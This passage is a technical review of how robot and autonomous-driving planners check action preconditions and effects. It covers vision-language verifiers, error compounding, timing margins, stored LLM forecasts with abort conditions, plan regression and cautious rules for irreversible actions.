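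Oloo and colleagues tested VAP-TAMP on a wheeled robot with an arm and a wrist camera. It succeeded in 88% of 100 trials across four tasks, such as cutting a lemon and storing firewood, and something unexpected happened in 72 of the trials. OK-Robot, which also uses a vision-language model to handle surprises but does not move for a better view, succeeded in 76%. COWP, which plans tasks with a language model's help but has no motion planner, succeeded in 69%. If each system had 100 trials, VAP-TAMP's lead over OK-Robot is a little more than two standard errors. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of moving the camera.

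A simulation gives a cleaner test of the questions because the camera stayed in a fixed position on the robot. Oloo and colleagues deliberately made half of all grasps and cuts fail, along with a tenth of simpler actions such as opening a door. VAP-TAMP completed 66.5% of the tasks when it checked both preconditions and effects, 53.0% with effects alone and about 41% with preconditions alone. Checking preconditions as well as effects therefore added 13.5 percentage points, even though the failures happened during actions, which favours checking effects. Questions about a visible fact, such as whether the robot is holding the cup, worked better than questions about whether an action is possible.

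*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It also used vision-language models to check preconditions and effects through yes-or-no questions, and compared this with letting the models choose the actions themselves. Averaged over five open models, checking solved 46% of tasks with coloured blocks on a table, while direct choice solved 9%. In a simulated household, checking solved only 5% and direct choice 34%, even though the simulator supplied facts about objects out of view. The household tasks need many more judgements about cluttered scenes, and one wrong answer can lead the planner to choose the wrong actions.

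Vision-language models are particularly weak at judging spatial relations. *Guardian* (2025) describes one that checks robots' plans and actions. In its published failure cases, the model confused whether a pot was above or below a burner, and missed that an object was upside down. Many execution conditions depend on such relations.

### A fixed checklist for each action

The length of the conversation can also affect the answers. In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) let vision-language models steer a simulated human body through furnished houses. Every half second, the model received the body's view and a written history, then picked one of eight skills, such as walking, turning or sitting down. As the history grew, the models' spatial judgments got worse, and they sometimes reported reaching an object that was still far away.

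The verifier in HumanCLAW therefore ignores the history. It asks a fixed set of questions about the proposed skill and answers them from the current view alone:

| Proposed skill | Questions |
|---|---|
| Walk forward | Is the way free? Would the body bump into something? Does walking on serve the goal? |
| Stop | Is the task finished? Has the body reached the target? |
| Climb up or down | Is there a stair under the feet? Does the body face the stairs? |
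| Turn before sitting | Does the body touch the seat? Will the turn put the seat right behind it? |
| Step back | None |

If a check fails, the verifier replaces the skill with another from the same set, so the veto and the new action arrive together.

Stepping back has no check because the view shows nothing behind the body. A guess would be useless, but without a check every backward step goes ahead. Sitting down poses the same problem, since the seat is behind the body by then. The designers addressed this by asking about the seat before the turn, while it is still in view, but the verifier must then predict where the seat will be instead of observing it.

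Siyao and colleagues measured the verifier's effect by removing it in 100 test episodes with the open model Gemma-4-31B. The share of episodes in which the body reached its target and stopped there fell from 27% to 2%, and successful sitting fell from 18.9% to zero. The share in which it found the target fell only from 58% to 51%. Episodes also ended after an average of 47.5 steps instead of 78.5, so the verifier seems to have helped mainly by blocking premature stops. The body touched an obstacle in more of its steps with the verifier (41.4%) than without it (33.2%), perhaps because an agent that stops early spends less time near furniture.

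Many false passes remained even with the verifier. Across nine models in the full benchmark, the agent found its target but failed to reach it in 3,706 episodes. In 30% of these it stopped more than 20 centimetres short, although the checklist includes a check that the body has arrived. In another 14% it kept trying to walk forward against an obstacle, although the checklist includes a check that the path is clear. In 513 further episodes the agent reached the seat but failed to sit on it, and in 58% of those it sat down but missed the seat. The best model, Gemini-3.1, completed 16.8% of the tasks that included sitting.

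### Checking only what could change the action

A verifier can skip checks that have no bearing on the action. Pham Cong and colleagues compare this to a driver who checks the blind spot before changing lanes, because a car there would change the decision, but not when driving straight. Their method, decision-guided speculative perception (DGSP), tests the planner with imaginary objects to find the places where a real object would change its decision.

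A detector first searches a small copy of the camera image, 320 pixels along its longer side. Its list of objects, *S*, gives a provisional action. The program then places an imaginary vehicle at points on a grid across the road ahead and calculates whether the action would change. The points where it would change form the sensitivity field:

field(*S*) = { *x* : action(*S* with an object added at *x*) ≠ action(*S*) }

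When the car is travelling at 10 metres per second on an empty road, the braking controller's field is the corridor up to 56 metres ahead. If the controller is already slowing down for a detected car, only an object that requires hard braking could change the action, so the field shrinks to the nearest 20 metres. If the controller is already braking hard, no additional object could change the action, so the field is empty.

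The provisional action may also be based on a mistake, such as a shadow that the detector took for a car. DGSP therefore collects the *support*, the detected objects whose demand is high enough to justify the current action. It re-examines only the field and the support, using a sharper image that is 960 pixels along its longer side. If the new detections change the action, the field and support change too, and DGSP repeats the procedure until it has examined every region in the current field and support.

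The controller can ignore unseen objects outside the field and detected objects outside the support because neither can change the action. Suppose the action is "slow down", so the largest demand lies between 1.0 and 3.5. Any unseen object outside the field has a demand below 3.5, so the largest demand stays below 3.5 however many such objects there are. Any detected object outside the support has a demand below 1.0, so even if all of those detections are mistakes, an object that justifies slowing down remains.

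The argument works because the controller responds only to the largest demand. If it added demands, two unseen objects with demands of 0.6 each would be harmless alone but would cross the threshold of 1.0 together.

Pham Cong and colleagues prove the general result under four conditions. The first two are that objects that are irrelevant one by one are also irrelevant together, and that the support is enough to sustain the action. The braking controller meets both exactly. The other two are that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped region as in the whole image, and that the examined regions contain every object that matters. Real images meet these two only approximately, and nothing checks them while the car is driving. When all four hold, the theorem guarantees the action that a search of the whole sharper image would have produced, though that action can still be wrong.

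On recordings from three driving datasets, DGSP chose the same action as the full search on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. With the small image alone, the figure was 78.8% to 92.7%. On frames where the object that mattered most for braking went undetected in the small image, DGSP matched the full search 88% to 94% of the time, compared with 75% to 81% for an image uniformly shrunk to 512 pixels.

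High agreement does not mean that the car brakes whenever it should. Pham Cong and colleagues also compared the actions with the braking that the datasets' three-dimensional labels called for. For the condition "nothing ahead requires braking", a missed braking episode is a false pass and an unnecessary one is a false veto:

| Dataset (episodes that required braking) | Small image: missed / unnecessary | Full search: missed / unnecessary | DGSP: missed / unnecessary |
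|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (147) | 51 / 210 | 45 / 65 | 48 / 41 |
| Argoverse 2 (190) | 34 / 376 | 34 / 65 | 42 / 44 |
| Argoverse-HD (71) | 21 / 408 | 34 / 73 | 36 / 44 |

DGSP braked unnecessarily less often than the full search but missed a few more of the episodes that required braking, because it ignored false detections, and sometimes real objects, outside the regions it examined. Both methods missed between about a fifth and a half of these episodes. Agreement over all frames looks much better because 76% to 90% of frames required no braking, and the methods nearly always agree on those. A verifier's accuracy over all frames can therefore be misleading. The tests used one camera and a detector without special training on driving images, so these rates don't describe a production car.

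### How errors add up over a plan

A verifier that judges each condition correctly 98% of the time can still wrongly block an action in most long plans. Suppose an action has five conditions, all of them true, and the errors are independent. The verifier lets the action run only if it judges all five correctly, which has a probability of 0.98⁵ = 0.904, so it wrongly vetoes the action 9.6% of the time. A plan of 20 such actions needs 100 correct judgements, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.133, so the plan meets at least one false veto 87% of the time. To reduce this to 10%, the verifier would have to be right about each condition 99.9% of the time.

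If one of the five conditions is false, the verifier lets the action run (a false pass) only if it misjudges that condition and judges the other four correctly. The probability of this is 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 1.8%. If two conditions are false, the probability of a false pass drops to 0.04%. Adding conditions to an action therefore leads to more false vetoes and slightly fewer false passes.

How reliable a veto is also depends on how often conditions are false. Suppose one action in ten has one false condition. Out of 100 actions, the verifier then correctly blocks about 9.8 and wrongly blocks about 8.6, so nearly half of its vetoes are wrong. Over 20 actions, the chance that it passes at least one action with a false condition is 3.6%.

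*SkillWrapper* (2025) reports that a vision-language model judged statements about the scene correctly 98.5% of the time on a two-armed robot and 86.7% on a single-armed one. If those rates applied to true conditions and the errors were independent, an action whose five conditions were all true would be wrongly blocked 7% of the time on the two-armed robot and 51% on the single-armed one. The paper notes that one wrong truth value can make planning fail.

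Repeating a check can reduce errors. If two independent checks must both pass, the false-pass rate for a single condition falls from 2% to 0.04%, but the false-veto rate rises to 4%. If only one of them must pass, the false-pass rate is 4% and the false-veto rate is 0.04%. Requiring two of three independent checks to pass lowers both rates to 0.12%. These gains disappear if the checks make the same mistakes.

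### Errors that planner and verifier share

A separate verifier also seems very effective if its errors are assumed to be independent of the planner's. If each program independently overlooks a motorcycle in 2% of cases, both overlook it once in 2,500 cases. But if glare hides the motorcycle from their shared camera in 1% of cases, and each program still misses it in 2% of cases overall, both miss it about once in 99 cases, or 25 times as often.

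The detection results of Pham Cong and colleagues show that a detector's errors on a small image and a sharper one are not independent. In the nuScenes recordings, the detector working on the small image missed 270 of the 1,093 objects that by themselves required braking. On the sharper image, the same detector missed 57% of those 270 objects, but only 1.3% of the 823 it had found in the small image. If the errors had been independent, the two shares would have been about equal. The corresponding shares were 45% and 0.5% in the second dataset, and 26% and 0.8% in the third. Small or partly hidden objects are hard to detect in either image.

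A verifier's average accuracy overstates its value as a safeguard, because the cases that matter most are those the planner has already misjudged. For example, the planner is most likely to propose a dangerous lane change when it has failed to detect a motorcycle. Engineers should therefore measure the verifier's error rate on such cases rather than on a random sample of traffic.

Checks by vision-language models are especially prone to repeating the same mistake. VAP-TAMP asks one model about one image in five different wordings, so five matching answers may only repeat one mistake. If a bowl hides the cup, for example, rewording the question does not bring it into view. Five independent answers, each right 90% of the time, would give a correct majority 99.1% of the time, but answers that share a model and an image are not independent. The plan verifier in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*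 (2026) likewise receives the same camera image as the planner. It can catch a plan to open a drawer that the image shows is already open, but not an obstacle outside the picture. HumanCLAW's verifier does not receive the planner's history but does share its view, which may be why it missed so many premature stops.

When shared errors persist, as with LLM-RCO's dirty lens, false vetoes cluster in the same plans. Fewer than 87% of plans then have a false veto, but an affected plan may have one at every step, and checking again with the same camera does not help.

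A second check can avoid repeating the first one's error if it uses a different source of information. VAP-TAMP moves its camera, which helps when something blocks the view but not when the model misinterprets the question. DGSP uses a sharper image, which helps with small objects but not with glare. For the lane change, a rear radar is a better second check than another camera image because sunlight does not blind it and it directly measures the distance the condition depends on.

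## How long a passed check stays good

When the verifier passes a condition, the result applies to the moment of the sensor reading. The controller relies on that result until the action ends, while other road users keep moving. To account for changes during the action, designers can set a stricter condition than the action itself needs, or keep checking while the action runs.

### The margin a condition needs

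Suppose a car has to be at least 12 metres behind the vehicle in front when its next action ends. The gap shrinks by at most 8 metres per second, the sensor reading is 0.2 seconds old when the action starts, and the action lasts one second. In those 1.2 seconds the gap can shrink by 9.6 metres, so the verifier has to require 21.6 metres:

threshold at the check = gap required at the end + closing speed × (sensing delay + action time)

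12 m + 8 m/s × (0.2 s + 1.0 s) = 21.6 m

The sensing delay runs from the reading to the start of the action, so it includes the time the verifier takes to return a verdict.

The time a passed check stays good is the measured gap minus the required gap, divided by the closing speed. With a required gap of 12 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres per second, a reading of 30 metres is good for (30 − 12) / 8 = 2.25 seconds. A reading of 14 metres is good for only 0.25 seconds, so it expires almost as soon as the action starts.

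The closing speed has to be an upper limit for the whole interval. If 8 metres per second is only the current value and the vehicle in front then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by another ½ × 6 × 1.2² = 4.3 metres, and the threshold rises to 25.9 metres. Any allowance for measurement error is added to that threshold.

Industrial robots that share a workspace with people already use margins of this kind. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) starts from the separation distance in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for such robots. This distance is the sum of how far the person moves before the robot reacts, how far the robot moves while reacting and stopping, and allowances for position errors and for a body part entering the sensor's field undetected. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the calculation uses an assumed speed of 1.6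 metres per second at distances above half a metre and 2.0 below.

Bricher and Müller timed four image-recognition programs from a light signal until the robot had slowed down. The delay was longest when the signal came just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the processing then had to run twice.

| Program detects | Longest delay | Distance a person covers | Error in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
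| Joints (pose estimation) | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m |
| Whole body, as a box | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.40 m |
| Whole body, as an outline | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.33 m |
| Body parts, as outlines | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m |

The slowest program was the most accurate, but its delay added far more distance than its accuracy saved. Delay and depth error together come to 1.45 metres for the body-part program and 0.69 metres for pose estimation. The robot still took about 22.8 seconds to do a screwing task with either program, possibly in part because pose estimation coped worse with partly hidden people and so slowed the robot unnecessarily. The tests involved one person and one task, and the delays are the longest measured in five minutes, so longer ones may be possible.

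These distances leave out the robot's stopping distance, because the robot in this study only slows to a speed at which a collision would not injure anyone. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* includes stopping and makes the closing speed explicit:

distance = (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *v*<sub>h</sub>) × (*t*<sub>sensor</sub> + *t*<sub>control</sub>) + (*v*<sub>r</sub>/2 + *v*<sub>h</sub>) × *t*<sub>stop</sub> + allowances

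Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>h</sub> are the speeds of the robot and the human towards each other. Only half the robot's speed is counted during the stop because it falls steadily to zero. With a robot at 1 metre per second, a human at 1.6, a delay of 0.3 seconds and a stop of 0.4 seconds, the distance is 0.78 metres for the delay plus 0.84 for the stop, or 1.62 metres before the allowances.

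### Conditions checked once and conditions watched throughout

For actions that take time, the planning language in *PDDL2.1* (2011) makes explicit when each condition has to hold. The person who writes the action marks it "at start", "over all" or "at end". For a lane change, the description might run:

```
change to the left lane    (duration: 4 seconds)
  at start:   the car is in the right lane
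  over all:   the left lane is clear beside and behind the car
  at end:     the gap to the vehicle in front is at least 12 metres
```

A lane change is supposed to make the first condition false, so a program that checked it throughout would cancel every lane change. The motorcycle violates the second condition when it arrives halfway through.

*Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (2011) shows how a planner can split an action into a start, a process with a running clock, and an end, and add an event that monitors the "over all" conditions, which must hold throughout the action. In the planner's model, this event can occur at the instant a condition fails, but a real car gets readings only at intervals and needs time to respond to them.

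Checking a condition repeatedly during an action reduces the necessary margin if the car can interrupt the action. Suppose the car checks the gap every 0.1 seconds, each reading is 0.2 seconds old when the check finishes, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. The gap can then shrink for up to 0.6 seconds before the brakes respond, so the threshold falls from 21.6 metres to 12 + 8 × 0.6 = 16.8 metres, plus the distance lost while the brakes reduce the closing speed. The saving grows with the length of the action. A single check before a four-second action would require 12 + 8 × 4.2 = 45.6 metres, but with repeated checks the threshold stays at 16.8 metres plus the same allowance for braking.

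The smaller margin is enough only while the car can still safely abandon the manoeuvre. If the car is halfway across the lane marking when the motorcycle appears, stopping or swerving back may be no safer than continuing. Before crossing the marking, the car therefore needs the full margin for the rest of the manoeuvre.

### A stored forecast that the car can cancel

*Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026) describes a highway driving system that uses both kinds of check. A language model in the cloud chooses what the car should do over the next few seconds, and a program in the car stores this choice with the conditions under which the program may keep using it.

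To prepare the choice, the system generates several possible futures for each available action: change left, change right, keep speed, speed up or slow down. Some futures assume ordinary traffic. Others assume that a nearby vehicle brakes hard or cuts in, or that a hazard such as a blocked lane appears. A fixed formula scores the futures, and the language model selects one from a shortlist. The result is a stored forecast, which might look like this:

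```
action:               keep speed
issued at:            step 0
horizon:              4 steps
validity conditions:  front_gap_ge:12.0
abort conditions:     min_ttc_lt:2.0
fallback:             slow down
authority:            medium
```

A *validity condition* must stay true while the stored plan is in use. An *abort condition* cancels the plan as soon as it becomes true. Here the gap in front must be at least 12 metres, and the forecast ends if the minimum time to collision drops below 2 seconds.

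Each condition consists of a quantity (the front gap, the minimum time to collision or a drift score), a comparison ("at least", "more than", "at most" or "less than") and a number. If the language model writes anything else, the program discards the forecast and takes the action that the fixed formula ranks highest. This lets the program check every condition without interpreting free text. But no condition can refer to the gap behind the car, so the model can express "the left lane is clear behind the car" only to the extent that the time to collision covers vehicles there.

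In this grammar, every validity condition has an equivalent abort condition. Requiring `front_gap_ge:12.0` to stay true is the same as cancelling when `front_gap_lt:12.0` becomes true. But if the radar delivers no reading, a program that requires proof of validity will cancel the forecast, while one that cancels only on proof of an abort condition will carry on.

The program cancels a forecast on any of four grounds:

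1. The horizon has passed.
2. The drift score exceeds its limit.
3. A validity condition is false.
4. An abort condition is true.

The drift score measures how much worse the situation has become than the forecast expected:

*d* = *w*<sub>1</sub> × (shortfall in gap / expected gap) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (shortfall in time to collision / expected time) + *w*<sub>3</sub> × (1 if the car is in the wrong lane)

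The score cannot exceed 1. The forecast's authority level sets the limit for drift, so some forecasts are allowed more deviation than others, but the level does not affect the other three grounds.

To trace the example forecast, suppose that the first two weights are 0.4, the drift limit is 0.5, and the forecast expects a gap of 22 metres and a time to collision of 11 seconds. The car follows a truck at 22 metres per second, and the program checks the forecast once a second. Shortly after step 1, the truck starts to brake:

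| Step | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 m | 2 m/s | 15.0 s | 0 | keep speed |
| 1 | 28.0 m | 2 m/s | 14.0 s | 0 | keep speed |
| 2 | 24.5 m | 5 m/s | 4.9 s | 0.22 | keep speed |
| 3 | 17.0 m | 10 m/s | 1.7 s | 0.43 | cancel, slow down |

At step 3 the forecast has not expired, the drift is below its limit and the gap is well over 12 metres, so only the abort condition cancels the forecast. The validity condition would have allowed another second at full speed, leaving a gap of 7 metres or less. Under the margin formula, the gap condition would have to require 22 metres at this closing speed to keep 12 metres until the next check, even with no sensing delay.

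The cancellation also comes late. If the truck brakes to a standstill at 5 metres per second squared, the car has to brake at 7.7, which is close to the limit on a dry road, so the outcome depends heavily on how hard the fallback brakes. If the program had cancelled the forecast one second earlier, braking at 4.5 would have been enough. With a drift limit of 0.20, it would have cancelled at step 2.

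### What a longer horizon gains

Qiu and Schotten measure the benefit of storing forecasts by the *effective lag*:

effective lag = time to select a forecast + time to decide on an action − horizon

An effective lag of zero means a forecast lasts as long as the calls to the language models take. If the system requests the next forecast early enough, it can have a replacement ready when the current one expires.

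They tested horizons from 1 to 12 seconds with GPT-5.4 mini in a simulated three-lane highway with 20 other vehicles. Adding the horizon back to the published lag gives the time that the model calls took:

| Horizon | Effective lag | Time for model calls | Mean speed | Collision-free episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | +3.07 s | 4.07 s | 73.4 km/h | 10 of 10 |
| 2 s | +1.97 s | 3.97 s | 70.2 km/h | 10 of 10 |
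| 4 s | −0.01 s | 3.99 s | 68.7 km/h | 10 of 10 |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 4.02 s | 67.1 km/h | 10 of 10 |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 4.21 s | 50.0 km/h | 10 of 10 |

The calls took about four seconds whatever the horizon, so the lag falls at longer horizons only because the formula subtracts the horizon. This model therefore needs a horizon of about four seconds to have the next plan ready when the current one runs out.

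A negative lag does not make the information fresher. In a separate test at a horizon of 3 seconds, the program replayed stored forecasts without a second language model, and the effective lag was −1.22 seconds, so selecting a forecast took about 1.8 seconds. On a real road, a forecast with a 12-second horizon would be based on a scene almost 14 seconds old when it expired. At a closing speed of 8 metres per second, a single check would cover that period only if the gap were over 120 metres, so the forecast is usable only if the program keeps checking it.

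The full system also calls a second language model to choose the action under the current forecast. At the same 3-second horizon, the full system's effective lag was +0.40 seconds, so the second model seems to add about 1.6 seconds per decision, and the simulated car makes one decision per second. A longer horizon spreads the time spent selecting forecasts over more steps, but it cannot shorten the call to the second model, which happens at every step. GPT-5.4 mini took only 0.97 seconds per decision when it drove directly, without a stored forecast.

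The simulation must have paused while the models ran. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, selecting and deciding together took 54 seconds, longer than the 20 seconds of simulated time in a whole episode, yet the car finished every episode without a collision. So the collision results don't show how the car would perform if the answers came late.

Qiu and Schotten suggest that the car slowed down at long horizons because outdated forecasts lead to cautious driving instead of crashes. However, a longer horizon in this test also meant that the system projected each possible future further ahead. Projecting a small difference in speed over 12 seconds makes many gaps look dangerous, which could lead the model to choose slower actions from the start. A test that changed only how long the car reuses a forecast would separate the two explanations. *Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025), a version of the LLM-RCO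 paper, gives some reason to doubt Qiu and Schotten's explanation, because it reports that LLM-RCO's infractions rose sharply when plans became long.

### Do the conditions keep the car safe?

Qiu and Schotten attribute the system's safety to the validity and abort conditions and say the drift score controls how often the forecast is renewed. Their main evidence is a test with five drift limits. One of them was 1.00, which switches the drift check off because the score can never exceed it. The car had no collisions at that setting, so they conclude that the other checks must be preventing collisions.

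But the car had no collisions in any of the 20 combinations of drift limit, horizon, types of future and number of shortlisted futures that Qiu and Schotten tested. The five language models that drove directly, with no stored forecast or conditions to check, had no collisions either, so these results cannot show that the conditions prevent collisions. Qiu and Schotten do not claim that their method is safer than direct driving.

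The samples are also small. Each setting had ten 20-second episodes, and the ten traffic situations were the same across settings. A setting with no collisions in ten episodes could still have a true collision-free rate as low as 72%, at 95% confidence.

In one test, enforcing the conditions did not prevent every collision. When the program replayed the forecasts selected by Qwen3-235B, with the same conditions and fallbacks but no second language model, one of ten episodes had a collision. The conditions may have omitted the relevant vehicle, or the fallback may have come too late.

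Switching off the conditions and leaving everything else in place would show what they contribute, provided the traffic is hard enough to cause crashes without them. It would also help to count how often each of the four grounds is the first to cancel a forecast. The drift score may matter in such traffic, since a strict drift limit triggers a second before the abort condition in the truck example.

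### Checking the rest of the plan

The checks so far concern the action that is running or about to run, but a plan can also fail because of something that only a later action needs. Fikes covered this case in PLANEX1 by computing kernels backward through the plan, a method planning researchers now call *regression*. It works only if no action destroys something that later steps still need.

Vapsi, Borrajo and Veloso (2023), in *CLAPLEX*, give a three-action plan for an office robot: move from place c1 to c2, greet a person there, and move on to c4. Suppose that the last move also needs an open door between c2 and c4. Working backwards from the goal gives:

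| Point in the plan | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Goal | robot at c4, person greeted |
| Before moving from c2 to c4 | robot at c2, person greeted, door open |
| Before greeting the person | robot at c2, person at c2, door open |
| Before moving from c1 to c2 | robot at c1, person at c2, door open |

For example, the greeting makes "person greeted" true, so "person at c2" replaces that statement in the list. If the door closes during the first move, checking only the next action will not detect it, because greeting someone does not require an open door. The regressed condition fails before the greeting, so the planner can look for another route in the meantime.

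CLAPLEX turns a plan into a program that contains these checks:

```
p = regressed preconditions of the whole plan
for each action i:
    run action i
    if monitor(p, i) fails: stop
```

The program computes the conditions once at the beginning and stops as soon as one fails. It runs the first action without a check, which is reasonable only if the planner finished before its information about the starting state went out of date. It also checks only between actions, not during them, so if a door closes early in a long move, the program doesn't detect it until the robot arrives. Vapsi and her colleagues demonstrated their language on a real robot, but they used a hand-written program for avoiding obstacles and greeting people, so the demonstration did not test the automatic checks.

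Regression also determines when to watch each condition. "Robot at c2" is not on the list for the first move because it is not supposed to be true yet. Boutilier avoids the problem of watching a condition too early by assuming that no action in the plan establishes a condition that a later action needs.

The margin formula is a regression applied to a number. If the gap must be 12 metres after a one-second action and can shrink by 8 metres per second, it must be 20 metres before the action. Working back through three such actions gives 20, 28 and 36 metres, and a sensing delay of 0.2 seconds raises the last figure to 37.6. Requiring 37.6 metres before the first action would guarantee the gap for the whole plan but block many plans that would have worked, since traffic seldom closes at the maximum speed for three seconds. It is better to treat the early check as a warning to start replanning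 and to enforce the exact threshold, 21.6 metres, just before the last action.

A failed check doesn't have to end the plan either. Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, store the regressed condition for every point in the plan. After an unexpected change, their program looks for any point whose condition holds in the new situation and continues from there, which may mean skipping or repeating actions. For example, if somebody else opens the office robot's door and greets the person, the robot can go straight to c4.

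Little and Muise tested this on eight standard planning problems, such as operating a lift or restoring a power supply. In each run they changed one randomly chosen fact at a random step. They report that the monitor avoided replanning roughly half the time, but their detailed figures for one configuration are lower. The plan could continue in an average of 37% of runs on the smallest version of each problem and 19% on the largest. Results varied much more between problems than between sizes. The lift plans could continue after 67% of changes on the smallest version and 48% on the largest, while plans for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban could almost never continue, because they relied on nearly every fact that could change.

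Their method computes a simplified condition for facts that follow from other facts by rules, such as "this floor is reachable". If this condition holds and the planner's model is correct, the rest of the plan will work. If the condition fails, the plan might still have worked, so some of the alarms are false. In the tests, the world also changed only once per run, and the monitor received perfect information about the result. Traffic keeps changing after the check, so a regressed condition needs a margin, as any other condition does.

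### Fresh control at every tick

Another approach is to store as little of the plan as possible. Li and colleagues' controller computes a new command at every 50-millisecond tick of the simulator, so it needs neither a stored sequence of actions nor conditions for reusing one.

Two models divide the work. LMDrive's language model processes the instructions and camera images and stores its intermediate results. It adds a new image to this store every four ticks, or five times a second. At every tick, a much smaller model with 337 million parameters uses the store and the current image to predict the car's path. The computation takes about 32 milliseconds per tick, however long the car has been driving, because the large model does not reprocess its history.

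The small model always uses background information that is up to three ticks old. Li and colleagues trained it for this by hiding a random number of the latest images from the store. Its average path error on recorded drives was 0.031 metres, compared with 0.037 metres for a version trained only with an up-to-date store. The small model still receives the current image directly, so a motorcycle that has just appeared can influence the next command.

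This approach reduces the term in brackets in the margin formula. In the tests, a complete control step, including handling sensor data, took 58 milliseconds, slightly longer than a tick. If a command is 58 milliseconds old when it starts and stays in force for another 58, a gap closing at 8 metres per second shrinks by less than a metre before the next command.

On 32 short routes in CARLA, the results were:

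| Controller | New command | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | every second tick | 37.0% | 0.80 | 28.8 |
| New controller, repeated commands | every second tick | 82.1% | 0.45 | 34.0 |
| New controller | every tick | 94.0% | 0.37 | 32.9 |

Route completion rose by 57 percentage points, 45 from the new controller and 12 from giving it a fresh command at every tick. The small model also completed more of the route than LMDrive in two towns where it had not trained (84% and 94%, compared with 41% and 31%).

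The car did not become safer overall. Collisions with other vehicles rose from 3.2 per kilometre with LMDrive to 11.2 with the new controller. Because these are rates per kilometre, the longer distance alone does not explain the rise. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 10.3 to 2.2 per kilometre, and the car left its lane much less often. On eight routes of several kilometres in another town, the new controller completed 85% of the distance, but its many collisions and red-light violations reduced its driving score to 3.0. LMDrive completed only 13% but scored 6.0, largely because it stood still. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the training data, which contained little dense traffic, so the controller had up-to-date images but had not learnt how to respond to the vehicles in them.

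This design has no component that can block a command. A verifier could check each command before it reaches the brakes and steering, and Li and colleagues suggest using disagreement between the slow and fast models as a warning signal. Some decisions, such as crossing the lane marking, commit the car for longer than one tick, so they need a margin that covers the whole manoeuvre, however often the car computes new commands.

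## Unknown conditions and irreversible actions

Spray from a wet road can leave a car's rear radar without a usable reading. The condition "the left lane is clear beside and behind the car" is then undecided, because the evidence neither verifies nor refutes it. The controller must still choose whether to change lanes. If it does, the car may hit a motorcycle. If it doesn't, the car may stay behind a stopped van for as long as the spray lasts.

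Some verifiers, such as the one in VAP-TAMP, allow only yes or no answers, so they cannot report that a condition is unknown. In the plan language PLEXIL, conditions can be true, false or unknown. A PLEXIL step begins when its start condition becomes true, so it does not start while that condition is unknown. But a condition that must hold throughout the step stops it only on becoming false, so the step continues while that condition is unknown.

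### Two rules for acting without full knowledge

Planning research offers two general rules for deciding whether a robot may run an action. The optimistic rule allows the action unless the robot knows that a precondition is false. The cautious rule allows it only if the robot knows that every precondition is true, so the two rules differ only when a precondition is unknown.

The optimistic rule goes back to *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007), which describes a program that plans as if every action will have the most helpful of its possible outcomes. If something else happens, the program makes a new plan from the new situation. An earlier version, which assumed the most likely outcome, won the 2004 probabilistic planning competition, but both versions can do badly when a mistake can't be undone. In one competition problem, a car can take a road with spare tyres along it or a road without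 any, and a flat tyre with no spare ends the trip. Each version of FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials, while another planner reached it in all 30.

FF-Replan was designed for problems in which the current state is fully known and only the effects of actions are uncertain. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei et al., 2026) extends its optimistic approach to preconditions that a robot has not checked. Below, "the FF-Replan rule" refers to this extended version.

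The cautious rule comes from the K-replanner in Bonet and Geffner's *Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (2011). This planner assumes convenient values for unknown facts while it searches for a plan, but it executes an action only if the action's preconditions hold in every situation that its knowledge still allows. That knowledge can come from inference as well as from sensors. In one test, an agent hunting a monster on a grid smells it from a square with four neighbours. The agent has already visited three of them, so the monster must be in the fourth. SDR, a planner by Brafman and Shani (2014), likewise follows a plan only while it is safe to do so and then replans.

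Bonet and Geffner prove that their planner reaches the goal in a restricted class of problems, provided the robot can get from any reachable situation to any other. They add that planning on optimistic assumptions is not always a good idea when the robot cannot back up, which is the situation an irreversible action creates.

### An unforeseen repair on the Moon

In Huang and colleagues' running example, a rover maintains an uncrewed outpost near the lunar south pole. A power unit's breaker has tripped. The rover resets it, but it trips again within seconds because a module inside the unit has failed. The inventory record lists a spare, but the spare turns out to be unusable.

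Working modules of the right type sit in a neighbouring unit that is still powered. Removing one under power damages its connector, which the rover cannot repair, so flight rules require permission from Earth. A request takes 308.5 seconds, including 4.27 seconds each way and five minutes for the flight controllers to decide. The reply must arrive before Earth sets.

Permission is a precondition for removing the module, and it stays unknown until the controllers reply. The optimistic rule lets the rover remove the module while they are still deciding. The cautious rule makes the rover wait, but also makes it check each storage slot before reaching in, even though reaching into an empty slot would waste only a few seconds.

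Huang and colleagues combine the two rules in a method called asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR):

| Rule | Reversible action may run if | Irreversible action may run if |
|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan rule | no precondition is known to be false | no precondition is known to be false |
| K-replanner rule | every precondition is known to be true | every precondition is known to be true |
| AKR | no precondition is known to be false | every precondition is known to be true |

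An action is irreversible if the rover cannot return to the earlier situation using its reversible actions. The outpost has two irreversible actions: removing a module from a powered unit, and handing over cargo at its destination, where the cargo locks into place. A human crew could replace the damaged connector, but the definition covers only what the rover can do.

In the repair, the rover may therefore reset the breaker, look for the recorded spare and remove the failed module from the unpowered unit by assuming that any unknown preconditions hold. If an action with an unknown precondition fails, AKR requires the rover to check that precondition before trying another action that depends on it.

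### Knowledge that can become unknown again

AKR stores a value of true, false or unknown for each of about 360 statements about the outpost. At the start, it fills in only trusted facts, such as surveyed locations, which do not include the inventory record. The planner, which is a language model in the full simulation, may use the record to form hypotheses, but neither the record nor the planner's own claims can change a stored value.

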